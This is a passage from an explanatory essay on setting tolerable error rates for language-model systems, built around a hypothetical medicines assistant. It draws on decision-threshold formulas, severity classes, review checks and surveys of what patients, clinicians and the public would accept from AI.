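| Qwen3-32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 56.5% |

The four models look nearly interchangeable in the last column, but Llama missed four times as large a share of the clauses as Gemini, and Gemini invented clauses two and a half times as often as Llama. A lawyer who reads every flagged clause might prefer Gemini, because it is easier to reject an invented clause than to notice a missing one. If nobody reads the flagged clauses, the invented ones end up in the client's file.

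GPT-5.2 and Qwen look alike in all three columns, but they made different content errors. Qwen left out a condition in 23.7% of its content errors, while GPT-5.2 added a nonexistent one in 21.0%. Most of the errors, 62–71% across the four models, concerned the scope of a clause and had no clear direction. Error rates also varied by subject. Among the clauses they found, the models got 65–74% of numeric clauses and obligations wrong, but only 29–35% of clauses about dates and periods. Llama had the best overall accuracy at deciding whether a clause was present (89.0%), but it still missed 52.8% of the numeric clauses.

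Rates above 50% partly reflect a strict definition of error, since the grader rejected any extract with a missing exception or a different amount. Yadav and Gurugubelli did not check the grader against human experts, and the contracts were all American and in English. They also tried to reduce errors by having copies of a fifth model debate each extraction. Invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but clauses with wrong content only fell from 642 to 641, which is another reason to count the types of error separately.

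### How many severity classes

Sorting errors into severity classes allows a stricter limit for the most harmful ones, but a fine scale is hard to apply consistently. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), raters agreed closely on whether an answer was accurate, with a kappa of 0.856 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed much less on the severity of harm, with a kappa of 0.369. Two classes with a written rule for telling them apart will probably give more consistent results than five classes without one.

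Asgari and colleagues also tried a finer scheme, adapted from rules for medical devices, that combines five levels of harm with five levels of likelihood. Its lowest likelihood level covers errors that occur less than 1% of the time. That level is too broad for a busy system like the medicines assistant, where 1% of answers is 100 a day.

Another approach is to weight errors by severity and add them up, as Wu and colleagues do to rank systems. A weighted total is convenient for ranking but unsuitable as a limit, because a system can offset severe errors by making fewer minor ones. If a severe error counts ten times as much as a minor one, 10 severe errors and 100 minor ones give the same total as 200 minor errors and no severe ones. Setting a separate limit for each severity class prevents this.

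Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a risk-weighted score for medical advice that needs no expert graders. A program searches each reply for risky phrases, such as instructions to stop a drug, dose changes, advice to seek or avoid urgent care, and the names of high-alert drugs like insulin. Each phrase has a weight, and the score is:

score = (sum of the weights of the phrases present) ÷ [1 + log(1 + length of the reply)]

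The division stops replies from scoring high merely because they are long. Doshi ran 200 synthetic patient questions through three small models of the same family. The largest gave treatment instructions in 31.0% of its replies and urgent-care advice in 33.5%, compared with 2.5% and 2.0% for the middle one.

The score doesn't measure error, as Doshi acknowledges, because the program never checks whether the advice is right. Correctly sending a patient with chest pain to hospital raises the score, and a bland reply that omits a dangerous interaction can score zero. Doshi set the weights by hand, and keyword matching misses subtler advice. The three models were also old and never stated a dose, so the study contains no evidence about dosing errors. A developer could still use the list of risky phrases to choose which answers a pharmacist should check first.

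### Claims, answers, conversations and decisions

An error rate also needs a unit, such as a claim, an answer or a conversation, because an answer with more claims is more likely to contain an error. If 1% of a model's claims are wrong and each answer contains 20 claims with independent errors, 18% of answers (1 − 0.99²⁰) contain an error. In a conversation of three such answers, the chance of at least one error is 45%. To keep errors to 1% of answers, the model could get at most about one claim in 2,000 wrong.

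A patient's decision may depend on just one of the 20 claims, such as the dose. The share of decisions that go wrong could then be close to 1%, even though 18% of answers contain an error. It could also be much higher if patients act on the claims the model most often gets wrong.

Errors are rarely independent. A model that confuses two drugs with similar names will probably get several facts wrong in the same answer. With 10,000 answers of 20 claims each, a 1% rate means 2,000 wrong claims. The number of answers affected depends on how they are spread:

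| How the 2,000 wrong claims fall | Answers with an error |
|---|---|
| One per answer | 2,000 (20%) |
| Independently | About 1,820 (18%) |
| In groups of five | 400 (4%) |
| All 20 claims in an answer wrong | 100 (1%) |

Converting an error rate per claim into an error rate per answer requires knowing how the errors cluster, so it is safer to measure the error rate per answer directly.

Errors can also cluster across patients. If the assistant is wrong about how two drugs interact and 20 people a day ask about them, all 20 get the same wrong answer every day until someone corrects it. This adds only 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate, but the rate is 100% for people who take that combination.

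OpenAI's figures show how much error rates depend on whether claims or answers are counted. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one major error. These were 4.5% and 4.8% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, and 12.7% and 22.0% for the older o3. The o3 error rate was thus 2.8 times GPT-5's by claim and 4.6 times by answer. GPT-5's answers averaged about 7.5 claims, so if errors were independent, about 29% of its answers would have contained at least one. The 4.8% is lower partly because it covers only major errors and perhaps also because errors cluster in the same answers, but the chart doesn't separate the two effects.

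A later model showed the opposite pattern, improving more per claim than per answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than its predecessor's, and its full answers were 18% less likely to contain an error.

A company can also publish very different error rates for the same model on the same day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9% of answers written with web search had no errors, so 6.1% had at least one. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five subject areas with browsing, but the sentence giving that rate doesn't specify whether it is a share of claims or of answers. Both figures come from automated graders, which also make mistakes.

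### Severe and minor errors for the medicines assistant

For the medicines assistant, the unit for counting errors is the answer, because a patient may act on any answer without asking a second question. A severe error is a fabrication or omission that could lead to a wrong dose or a missed interaction if the patient followed the answer. Any other fabrication or omission is a minor error. An answer with several errors counts once, as severe if any of them is severe. A correction later in the conversation doesn't cancel an error, since the patient may already have taken the tablets. Advice to check with a pharmacist doesn't cancel an error either if the answer has already given a wrong dose.

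| What the assistant does | Class |
|---|---|
| Gives a child's dose as ten times the correct amount | Severe |
| Recommends ibuprofen to a patient who has mentioned taking warfarin, without a warning about bleeding | Severe (an omission) |
| Wrongly tells a patient to stop a medicine | Severe, because no dose is also a wrong dose |
| Gives the wrong year for a drug's approval | Minor |
| Leaves out a common, harmless side effect that the patient asked about | Minor (an omission) |
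| Declines to answer and refers the patient to a pharmacist | Abstention, which lowers coverage but is not an error |
| Correctly diagnoses a rash | Out of scope, with a separate count |

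## Calculating the highest tolerable error rate for a use

After describing the use and defining an error, a developer can calculate a limit from two quantities. Suppose that a correct answer brings a benefit b, and that a wrong answer does harm h if someone acts on it, both relative to having no system. If a share e of the answers is wrong, the average answer is worth:

(1 − e) × b − e × h

The system does more good than harm when this is above zero, which means:

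e < b ÷ (b + h)

Only the ratio of h to b matters, so the units can be money, minutes or years of healthy life, as long as they are the same for both.

| h ÷ b | Limit | A plausible task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Suggesting causes of a software fault, where testing a wrong suggestion wastes about as much time as a right one saves |
| 9 | 10% | Summarising meetings, where a good summary saves ten minutes and a bad one causes ninety minutes of misdirected work |
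| 99 | 1% | Telling a tenant the deadline for an appeal, where a wrong date can lose the case |

These limits are break-even points, at which using the system is no better than going without it, so a developer should aim well below them.

### The same calculation in medicine

Doctors use this reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues set out the standard version, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed, in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above:

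1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

If treatment helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the healthy, the doctor should treat at any probability of disease above 10%. The same rule applies to a language model if "the patient has the disease" is replaced with "the answer is right". The probability of a right answer is 1 − e, so the condition becomes 1 − e > h ÷ (b + h), which rearranges to the limit above. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model must be right more than 90% of the time.

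Net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006 as part of a method called decision curve analysis, weighs the same two things. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here w is H/B, the ratio of harm to benefit used in the earlier formula for a test's minimum accuracy. For a model that can decline questions, the formula reduces to the share of all questions it answers correctly, minus h/b times the share it answers wrongly. A declined question counts as zero if it leaves the user no worse off than without the system.

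The hypothetical model from the first section answered 85.5% of routine questions correctly and 2% wrongly, and 47.5% of harder questions correctly and 10% wrongly. If h is nine times b, its net benefit is 0.855 − 9 × 0.02 = 0.675 for routine questions and 0.475 − 9 × 0.10 = −0.425 for harder ones, so people with harder questions would be better off without it.

*Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the method's statistics, describes comparing a test with two defaults: intervening on everyone and intervening on no one. The equivalent defaults here are answering every question and having no system. Answering every routine question would give 90% right and 10% wrong answers, for a net benefit of zero, so the model's net benefit of 0.675 comes entirely from its ability to decline questions.

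### Adding a check

A check can raise the limit considerably. Suppose that it catches a share c of the errors and costs v per answer, and that a caught error leaves the user no worse off than without the system. The average answer is then worth (1 − e) × b − (1 − c) × e × h − v, and the limit becomes:

e < (b − v) ÷ [b + (1 − c) × h]

With b = 1 and h = 99, the limit depends on the check as follows:

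| Share of errors caught | Cost per answer | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 4.6% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 45% |

It is therefore dangerous to overestimate how many errors reviewers catch. If a developer assumes that reviewers catch 90% of errors and releases a system with an 8% error rate, but the reviewers catch only half, the average answer does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, the consultant John D. Cook gives a reason to expect such overestimates, which is that a model's errors tend to look plausible. For example, a model might wrongly give Chicago as the capital of Illinois, but not Seattle. Cook also notes that the effort of checking varies widely. A glance is enough to check a generated image, while a non-programmer cannot safely check code for a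 critical system.

Checking every answer is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost, which requires an error rate above v ÷ (c × h). With c = 0.9 and v = 0.1, that is 0.11%. The developer should release answers unchecked if the error rate is below 0.11%, check them if it is between 0.11% and 8.3%, and not use the system if it is above 8.3%. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived a similar pair of thresholds for doctors, who can withhold treatment, order a test first or treat without testing.

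A checker may also reject correct answers, which narrows the range of error rates at which checking is worthwhile from both ends. If it rejects 20% of correct answers, that range is only about 0.34% to 6.5%. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that detect false citations, found that checking with a language model wrongly flagged genuine citations and cost about a hundred times as much as checking with simple rules. It concludes that such checks are worthwhile only where false citations are common or where a person reviews the flagged ones.

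### The medicines assistant

The medicines assistant has two classes of error, so its condition needs two harms. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, a severe error costs 199 and a minor error costs 4. These weights are only illustrative. Since the share of correct answers is one minus both error rates, the condition is:

200 × (severe error rate) + 5 × (minor error rate) < 1

If 0.2% of answers contain a severe error, the first term is 0.4, which leaves room for minor errors in just under 12% of answers. With no minor errors, the severe error rate could approach 0.5%. A single limit on all errors would not work here, because any limit that allowed a system with only minor errors in 12% of its answers, which passes easily, would also allow one with only severe errors in 1% of its answers, which should fail.

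For 10,000 answers a day, severe errors in 0.2% and minor errors in 12% give this balance:

| | Answers a day | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8,780 | +8,780 |
| Minor error | 1,200 | −4,800 |
| Severe error | 20 | −3,980 |
| Total | 10,000 | 0 |

Twenty patients a day would get a severely wrong answer, and the service would do no net good. Reducing minor errors to 2% would raise the daily total to +5,000, but the 20 severe errors would remain.

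### Where the weights come from

The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to find. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to an older formula by Peirce, which assigns a "profit" to each correct positive decision and a "loss" to each false one. The paper says both are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Decision-makers therefore usually infer the ratio of the two from existing practice, as in the colon cancer example, or ask people for it. Korevaar and colleagues want clinical experts to weigh the consequences of errors, and say that including patients or their advocates may be desirable in some cases.

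*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) estimates the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis from data on malpractice claims. It assumes that a doctor faces one claim per 100,000 diagnoses, that two-thirds of claims involve a genuine error, and that 1% of diagnoses are wrong. About one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 then leads to a claim. At $500,000 per claim, the average error costs $333, although the paper also gives a figure of about $1,000. If a correct diagnosis were worth $10, the highest tolerable error rate would be 2.9% with the lower figure and 1.0% with the higher one.

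Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as what the organisation running the system would pay to avoid it. This counts only the organisation's own costs, so a patient who is harmed but never sues adds nothing to it. A hospital might use the figure to budget for lawsuits, but an error limit meant to protect patients needs an estimate of the patients' losses.

Patients also differ in how they value the same outcome. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Doubling that weight doubles the probability of disease needed to justify treatment. They suggest that such differences, along with regret and other departures from expected-value reasoning, help explain why doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the model's.

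They also warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the harm. If only one in ten wrong doses from the medicines assistant leads to an overdose, a developer who counts every wrong dose as an error should include a tenth of the harm of an overdose in h. A developer who counts only answers that led to overdoses as errors should include the full harm.

### How far the limit moves

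When h is much larger than b, doubling h roughly halves the limit. In the medicines assistant, a modest change to one weight can use up most of the room for error:

| Weights | Highest minor error rate, if 0.2% of answers have a severe error | Highest severe error rate, if 5% have a minor error |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 12% | 0.38% |
| Harm of a minor error doubled | 6.7% | 0.28% |
| Harm of a severe error doubled | 4.0% | 0.19% |
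| Benefit of a correct answer halved | 2.2% | 0.14% |

Halving the benefit changes the highest tolerable error rate the most. The benefit could easily be that much smaller, because a correct answer is worth much less to someone who would otherwise have phoned a pharmacy than to someone who would have guessed.

When h is uncertain, the right figure is its average, which depends mostly on the worst possibilities. If h is equally likely to be 20 or 2,000 times b, its average is 1,010 times b and the limit is about 0.1%. A developer who used a middle value of 200 times b would set the limit five times too high.

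Choosing between systems usually needs less precise weights than deciding whether to use one at all. Zellinger and Thomson found that, on difficult mathematics questions, models that reason at length were better on average once an error cost more than $0.20, if speed didn't matter. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) modelled a customer-service tool in which each error that reached a customer cost $50. The same error detector was best whether the tool made errors in 0.5% or 10% of queries. The costs were assumed, but the result suggests that a rough estimate can be enough to pick a detector.

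### Starting from risk tolerance

Some companies ask directly how much error is acceptable instead of weighing benefits and harms. In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024), Sarmah, Li and colleagues at the asset manager BlackRock adapt for this purpose the methods that financial firms use to manage risks from their models. Their procedure starts with the risks of the application and the risk tolerance of its stakeholders, particularly the business that owns it. The developer then collects answers that people have marked as sound or hallucinated, and uses them to choose a cut-off on an automatic quality score.

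To measure tolerance, they suggest offering stakeholders hypothetical trade-offs between accuracy and errors, then fitting a curve that allows for people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. A questionnaire would be simpler, but they note that questionnaires of this kind have known limitations. They treat the choice of method as beyond their scope and assume that stakeholders have already supplied a percentage, so their recipe leaves out the calculation that the break-even formula performs.

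It also has a problem converting the percentage into a cut-off. Sarmah and colleagues treat a tolerance of 5% hallucinations as a 95% confidence level. In several of their methods, this means that at least 95% of sound answers must pass the filter. This requirement sets a minimum sensitivity but doesn't limit the share of passed answers that are hallucinated. A stricter confidence level lowers the cut-off and lets more answers through.

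Sarmah and colleagues tested the methods on 7,703 answers, using three software packages to score how faithfully each answer followed its source. With the most direct method, the cut-off at the 97.5% level was zero for all three packages, so a stakeholder who would accept only 2.5% hallucinations would get a filter that removed none of them. They acknowledge that these cut-offs are uninformative at strict levels. A method called conformal prediction generally discriminated better, but with one package its cut-off also fell to zero at the 99% level.

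Newer methods control a more relevant quantity. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to keep the error rate among the answers a system gives below a level that the user specifies. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each question its own "risk budget". Someone still has to choose the level or budget, and the break-even formula could be used to calculate it. A question about a child's dose would then get a smaller budget than one about how to store tablets.

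### People who bear the errors

The total can be positive even when the system harms people who get little or none of the benefit, including some who never use it. For example, if the assistant wrongly tells a patient that it is safe to drive after taking a sedating antihistamine, the patient may injure someone else. If such harms increase the total harm from a severe error by 50%, the highest tolerable minor error rate falls from 12% to 8% at the same severe error rate.

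Benefits can also go to people other than those harmed by the errors. An insurer that replaces its telephone line with the assistant keeps the savings, while patients suffer from the errors. Counting those savings in b would let the insurer justify a higher error rate for patients. Calculating the limit from the patients' benefits and harms alone, and then assessing separately whether the service is affordable, is safer.

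Averaging across users raises a similar problem. Suppose nine-tenths of the questions in the earlier example are routine and the rest are harder. If h is nine times b, the net benefit is 0.565 overall but −0.425 for the harder questions. The developer should therefore apply the limit to each identifiable group and have the system decline questions from any group whose error rate exceeds it.

Rare disasters are also difficult to account for, because an expected-value calculation can include them only if someone estimates their probability. Suppose that one severe error in 1,000 kills a patient, and that a death counts as 1,000,000 times the benefit of a correct answer. This adds 1,000 to the average harm of a severe error and reduces the highest tolerable rate of severe errors from 0.5% to about 0.08%. At 20 severe errors a day, one patient would die every 50 days, but a test of 5,000 answers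 would probably include only about ten severe errors and no fatal one. The developer would need other evidence, such as records of poisonings, to estimate the probability of death, which accounts for most of h.

### Limiting the harm to any one person

Some philosophers object to adding up benefits and harms across people. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. People can object on their own behalf but can't combine their objections. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A contractualist would save Ann no matter how many people would get headaches. On this view, thousands of small conveniences could not justify poisoning 20 patients a day.

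One reply is that some of the benefits may be as serious as the harms. An average benefit of 1 could mean that every correct answer saves a little time, or that one correct answer in 199 prevents harm as serious as a severe error and the rest make no difference. The break-even formula gives the same error rate in both cases, but in the second the assistant prevents the same kind of harm that it causes. Even then, contractualists have trouble justifying a choice by the number of people helped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lifeguard who can save either five swimmers or one. Some contractualists accept tossing a coin, while others let the additional people on the larger side break the tie.

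Contractualists also disagree about when to judge an objection. Rüger discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will probably die. If objections are judged by the outcome, the children who die have the strongest one, which favours the first vaccine. Frick instead considers each child's prospects beforehand. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the riskier vaccine is worth 9.99 to every child, compared with 8 for the first.

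By Frick's reasoning, the assistant is acceptable if it improves every patient's prospects. This applies the break-even condition to each patient separately.

Rüger objects that this makes the answer depend on ignorance. Suppose a vaccine is certain to fail 1,000 children with a particular genetic trait. Frick would reject it if the doctors knew who those children were, but would have to accept it if they had lost the records, although just as many children would die. The assistant could have a similar flaw, such as always giving the wrong answer about one combination of drugs. Until someone finds the flaw, every patient seems to face the same small risk. Once it is found, the patients who take that combination clearly face a larger one, so a developer could make the system seem more acceptable by not looking for flaws. Frick's view partly guards against this, because it excuses ignorance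 only when finding out would cost more than people can reasonably be expected to spend. Testing common drug combinations is cheap enough that ignorance would rarely be excused.

Refusing to add up harms and benefits also has drawbacks. In a case by Derek Parfit, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, it implies giving one person 40 more years of life rather than giving that person and a million others five more years each. Bognar's *Trading off lives and livelihoods* argues against using contractualism to decide on measures such as lockdowns, for which governments have traditionally used cost-benefit analysis. A complete ban on severe errors would also rule out an assistant that made one severe error a year, no matter how many it prevented.

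### Combining a price with a cap

A practical compromise is to use expected value for ordinary errors and put a separate cap on severe ones. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose this for systems built on language models. They subtract the costs of operation, human review and ordinary failures from the value of the system's correct work. Severe clinical errors and leaks of sensitive personal data each have a maximum probability instead, and a system must meet all these caps before its net value counts.

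Abbas and colleagues describe the failure budgets for five kinds of use in words, from "moderate" for a research assistant to "extremely low" for severe errors in an offline clinical assistant. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives numerical caps. It allows 1 weighted failure per 1,000 requests for uses such as medical triage and credit decisions, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as 3 and a low-severity one as 0.5. If the medicines assistant's severe errors count as critical, 20 in 10,000 answers amount to 6 weighted failures per 1,000, six times the budget for triage.

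The paper cites banking and consumer-protection rules in support of the strictest budget but doesn't derive it from benefits and harms. Its worked example also wrongly reports that two serious failures in 100,000 credit decisions use 50% of the budget and trigger a warning, when the paper's formula gives 5%. The budget is a weighted total, so it also has the offsetting problem described in the previous section.

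A cap meant to protect individuals should also account for how often each person uses the system. At a severe error rate of 0.2%, a patient who asks one question a week has about a 10% chance of getting at least one severely wrong answer in a year, if the errors are independent. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a severe error rate of about 0.02%, or two severe errors a day across the service.

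## Whether to require more of a model than of a person

The break-even formula compares a system with what would happen without it. Without the system, a patient with a question about medicines might call a pharmacist, search the web or do nothing. Many people would rather compare a model with a professional, but they disagree about which one. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), on the accuracy requirement in the EU's AI Act, discusses whether to use average or best human performance, and whether a model should match it, exceed it or come close.

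For the medicines assistant, the choice can change the limit by a factor of nine. The table uses the weights from the previous section, with benefits and harms measured relative to getting no answer. An average answer is therefore worth 1 − 200 × (severe error rate) − 5 × (minor error rate). The severe error rates for the alternatives are hypothetical. Every source, including the assistant, makes minor errors in 2% of answers.

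| Comparison | Its severe error rate | Highest severe error rate for the assistant | Severe errors per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | – | 0.45% | 45 |
| Web search | 0.3% | 0.3% | 30 |
| Half of patients ring an average pharmacist, half get no answer | 0.1% for those who ring | 0.275% | 27.5 |
| Average pharmacist | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Best pharmacist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 5 |

Few patients can speak to the best pharmacist, so a limit of 0.05% would rule out systems that give better answers than most patients get now. But if a model makes fewer errors than any professional, a human standard is too loose, and the better comparison is with other models that patients could use.

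In the mixed case, the assistant could make almost three times as many severe errors as a pharmacist and still do more good than harm overall. But at a severe error rate of 0.2%, its average answer is worth 0.5 and the pharmacist's 0.7. Patients who stop ringing the pharmacist therefore lose 0.2 per question, while those who had no other help gain 0.5.

### What people say they would accept

Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults from the general population in Sweden. It described three medical tasks and how well people now perform them, then asked how many cases an AI could be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily. The answers for chest pain were:

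| | Nurse now | Physicians' requirement for AI | Public's requirement for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred, of 100 emergencies | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Referred, of 100 patients who don't need it | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also wanted AI to outperform people at assessing sore throats and at detecting heart attacks on an ECG. Reducing both kinds of error at once is much harder than reducing one. No study could prove that an AI had met the public's requirement. Even if it caught all 300 emergencies in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. The response rate was only 45% among physicians and 31% among the public, so the figures may not represent either group well.

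A Danish radiology department considered this question after an algorithm for grading knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) asked staff at a morning conference in 2022 what error rates they would accept from people and from AI on this task. The mean answers from 44 staff were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. The researchers excluded a 45th participant, who would accept 30% from people and 80% from AI and would have raised the means to 11.7% and 8.4%.

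In earlier research, human readers had made errors on 10–14% of such X-rays, and the same algorithm on 13%. The staff's limit for AI would therefore have ruled out an algorithm about as accurate as the human readers, some of whom would have exceeded the staff's limit for humans. The staff also set these limits without having to accept longer waits or higher costs in return for fewer errors.

Specialists often want AI to match the best of their profession. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists, about 16% of those invited. For AI that helps dermatologists with diagnosis, 52% wanted an error rate at least as low as the best dermatologist's. For AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma, 38% did.

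This is the opposite of what the formula for checks would imply, because a dermatologist is more likely than a non-specialist to catch the AI's mistakes. Their different alternatives to using the AI may explain this. A dermatologist gains little from advice no better than an average colleague's, but a health worker without specialist training could gain a great deal.

*A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in 2019 among 632 eye, skin and radiology specialists in Australia and New Zealand. For screening, 64% wanted AI to outperform the average specialist, and 80% wanted this for diagnostic support. Among the dermatologists, 63% wanted diagnostic support to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist. Attitudes may have softened by 2024, but both surveys had low response rates, so the difference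 could be due to who replied.

Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024), in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, interviewed 16 women at a Swedish hospital that was using AI to help read mammograms in a trial. The women were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than AI for missing a cancer, because they saw mistakes as part of being human. Most expected technology in healthcare to make no mistakes, though a few said that neither people nor AI could be right every time. They also preferred more false alarms to more missed cancers.

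The gap between people and AI nearly disappears when patients have to make trade-offs. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked people on a British eye charity's mailing list to rank 13 ways of assessing retinal scans. The options differed in error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), speed, whether a person or an AI read the scan first, and whether a second reader checked the result. The error rate accounted for 34% of the importance in participants' rankings, the second reader for another 34%, speed for 21%, and whether the first reader was human for 11%. On average, participants had almost no preference between a human and an AI as first reader.

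The published preference scores, when added up, imply that the average participant would prefer a 20% error rate with a check to a 5% error rate without one. Participants may have assumed that the check would remove most of the errors. Only 181 of the 374 people who responded completed the ranking, and they had volunteered for the survey, so they may not be typical patients.

A larger American experiment had a similar result. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* reports that 3,000 adults each evaluated 12 imaginary medical visits, comparing them in pairs. Participants were up to 32.5% more likely to choose a visit if the AI performed at or above a specialist's level, and 18.4% more likely if a clinician was present.

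### Acceptable risk and self-driving cars

Engineers and psychologists debated how much risk a new technology may carry long before language models existed. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, describes two of the main approaches. Starr's 1969 revealed-preference approach assumes that society has found a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of existing technologies. By this standard, a new technology is acceptable if it is no riskier than existing ones with similar benefits, so a self-driving car would only have to match human drivers. Fischhoff and colleagues' 1978 expressed-preference approach is to ask people what risk they would accept. People usually want lower risks from technologies that seem new, uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic.

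Liu and colleagues used the second approach in South Korea and China. They asked some participants about human-driven cars and others about self-driving ones, and varied the number of deaths. Participants implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe. The table converts the results to deaths per million people per year:

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |
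| Acceptable to half of participants, human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Acceptable to half of participants, self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Actual roads in both countries were far more dangerous than participants said they would accept, even from human drivers. Liu and colleagues explain that people tolerate the higher risk because they need to travel. Stated preferences leave out what people would have to give up for more safety, while someone using Starr's approach can mistake a risk people can't practically avoid for one they are content with.

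People may also demand very safe machines because they overrate themselves. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that only 11% of Americans would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves as safer drivers demanded safer cars. But people asked about a human Uber or Lyft driver also set high requirements. They were significantly more willing to ride than people asked about a self-driving car only at the two highest safety levels tested, 75% and 90% of accidents avoided. Much of the demand for safety therefore applies to any unfamiliar driver.

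People also underestimate how much harm human drivers do. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a UK survey in which the average guess for the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023 was 11,402, compared with an official figure of 29,711. About 37% of respondents said they would use a self-driving car as safe as a competent and careful driver, and about three-quarters would use a much safer one. But better information wouldn't necessarily remove the double standard, which Arvidsson and colleagues found even though they told respondents how often the nurse was wrong.

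The UK government has proposed holding self-driving cars to a standard between the average driver and the best. The Department for Transport's consultation document *Automated Vehicles* (2026) would require them to be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than the average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. The department decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined one in measurable terms and it would probably delay the cars' safety benefits. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, partly because trials in Britain are too small to show whether the cars meet it.

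A medicines assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day would produce data much faster, so a numerical limit would be more practical. The equivalent of the careful and competent driver might be a pharmacist who isn't rushed and looks up the dose before answering.

### Reasons for a stricter limit

A fault in a model can affect every user, as two of the women in the mammography interviews pointed out. Suppose 20 patients a day ask a pharmacist about a dangerous combination of drugs, and 1% of pharmacists wrongly believe it is safe. About 73 patients a year would get the wrong answer. If the patients instead ask an assistant that has a 1% chance of having the same fault, the expected number is also 73, but the actual number would be either zero or 7,300.

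Expected harm alone therefore doesn't justify a stricter limit here. A stricter limit makes sense if many mistakes caused by one fault are worse than the same number of scattered mistakes, for example because they drive patients away from a useful service. But a developer who finds the fault can correct it for everyone at once, whereas thousands of pharmacists would each have to learn of it.

Errors in fluent answers are also hard to notice. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and number of citations, which can hide factual mistakes. In *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a representative of organisations that provide free legal help describes AI tools as "confidently wrong" and "seen as more reliable". The formula for checks already includes the share of errors caught, so a developer who has measured that share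 shouldn't tighten the limit again because errors are hard to notice.

It may be unclear who is responsible when a model is wrong. Most of the women in the mammography interviews would hold the radiologist responsible. The dermatologists in Scheetz and colleagues' survey were most concerned about legal liability for machine error. If patients are less likely to get compensation for a model's mistake than for a doctor's, the model's mistake does them more harm, and the limit on the model's error rate should be lower. Clear rules on liability would address the problem more directly.

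*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) argues that AI capable of causing real harm should meet at least the standard applied to a person in the same situation, such as a nurse diagnosing sepsis. This leaves open whether to require more. *Truthful AI* (2021) argues for requiring more when AI can do better, because high standards may be less burdensome to impose on AI than on people. People find it hard to avoid every careless falsehood, whereas future AI systems might do so consistently, and checking compliance could be much cheaper. But imposing such a standard before systems can meet it leaves users without them.

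### The cost of waiting

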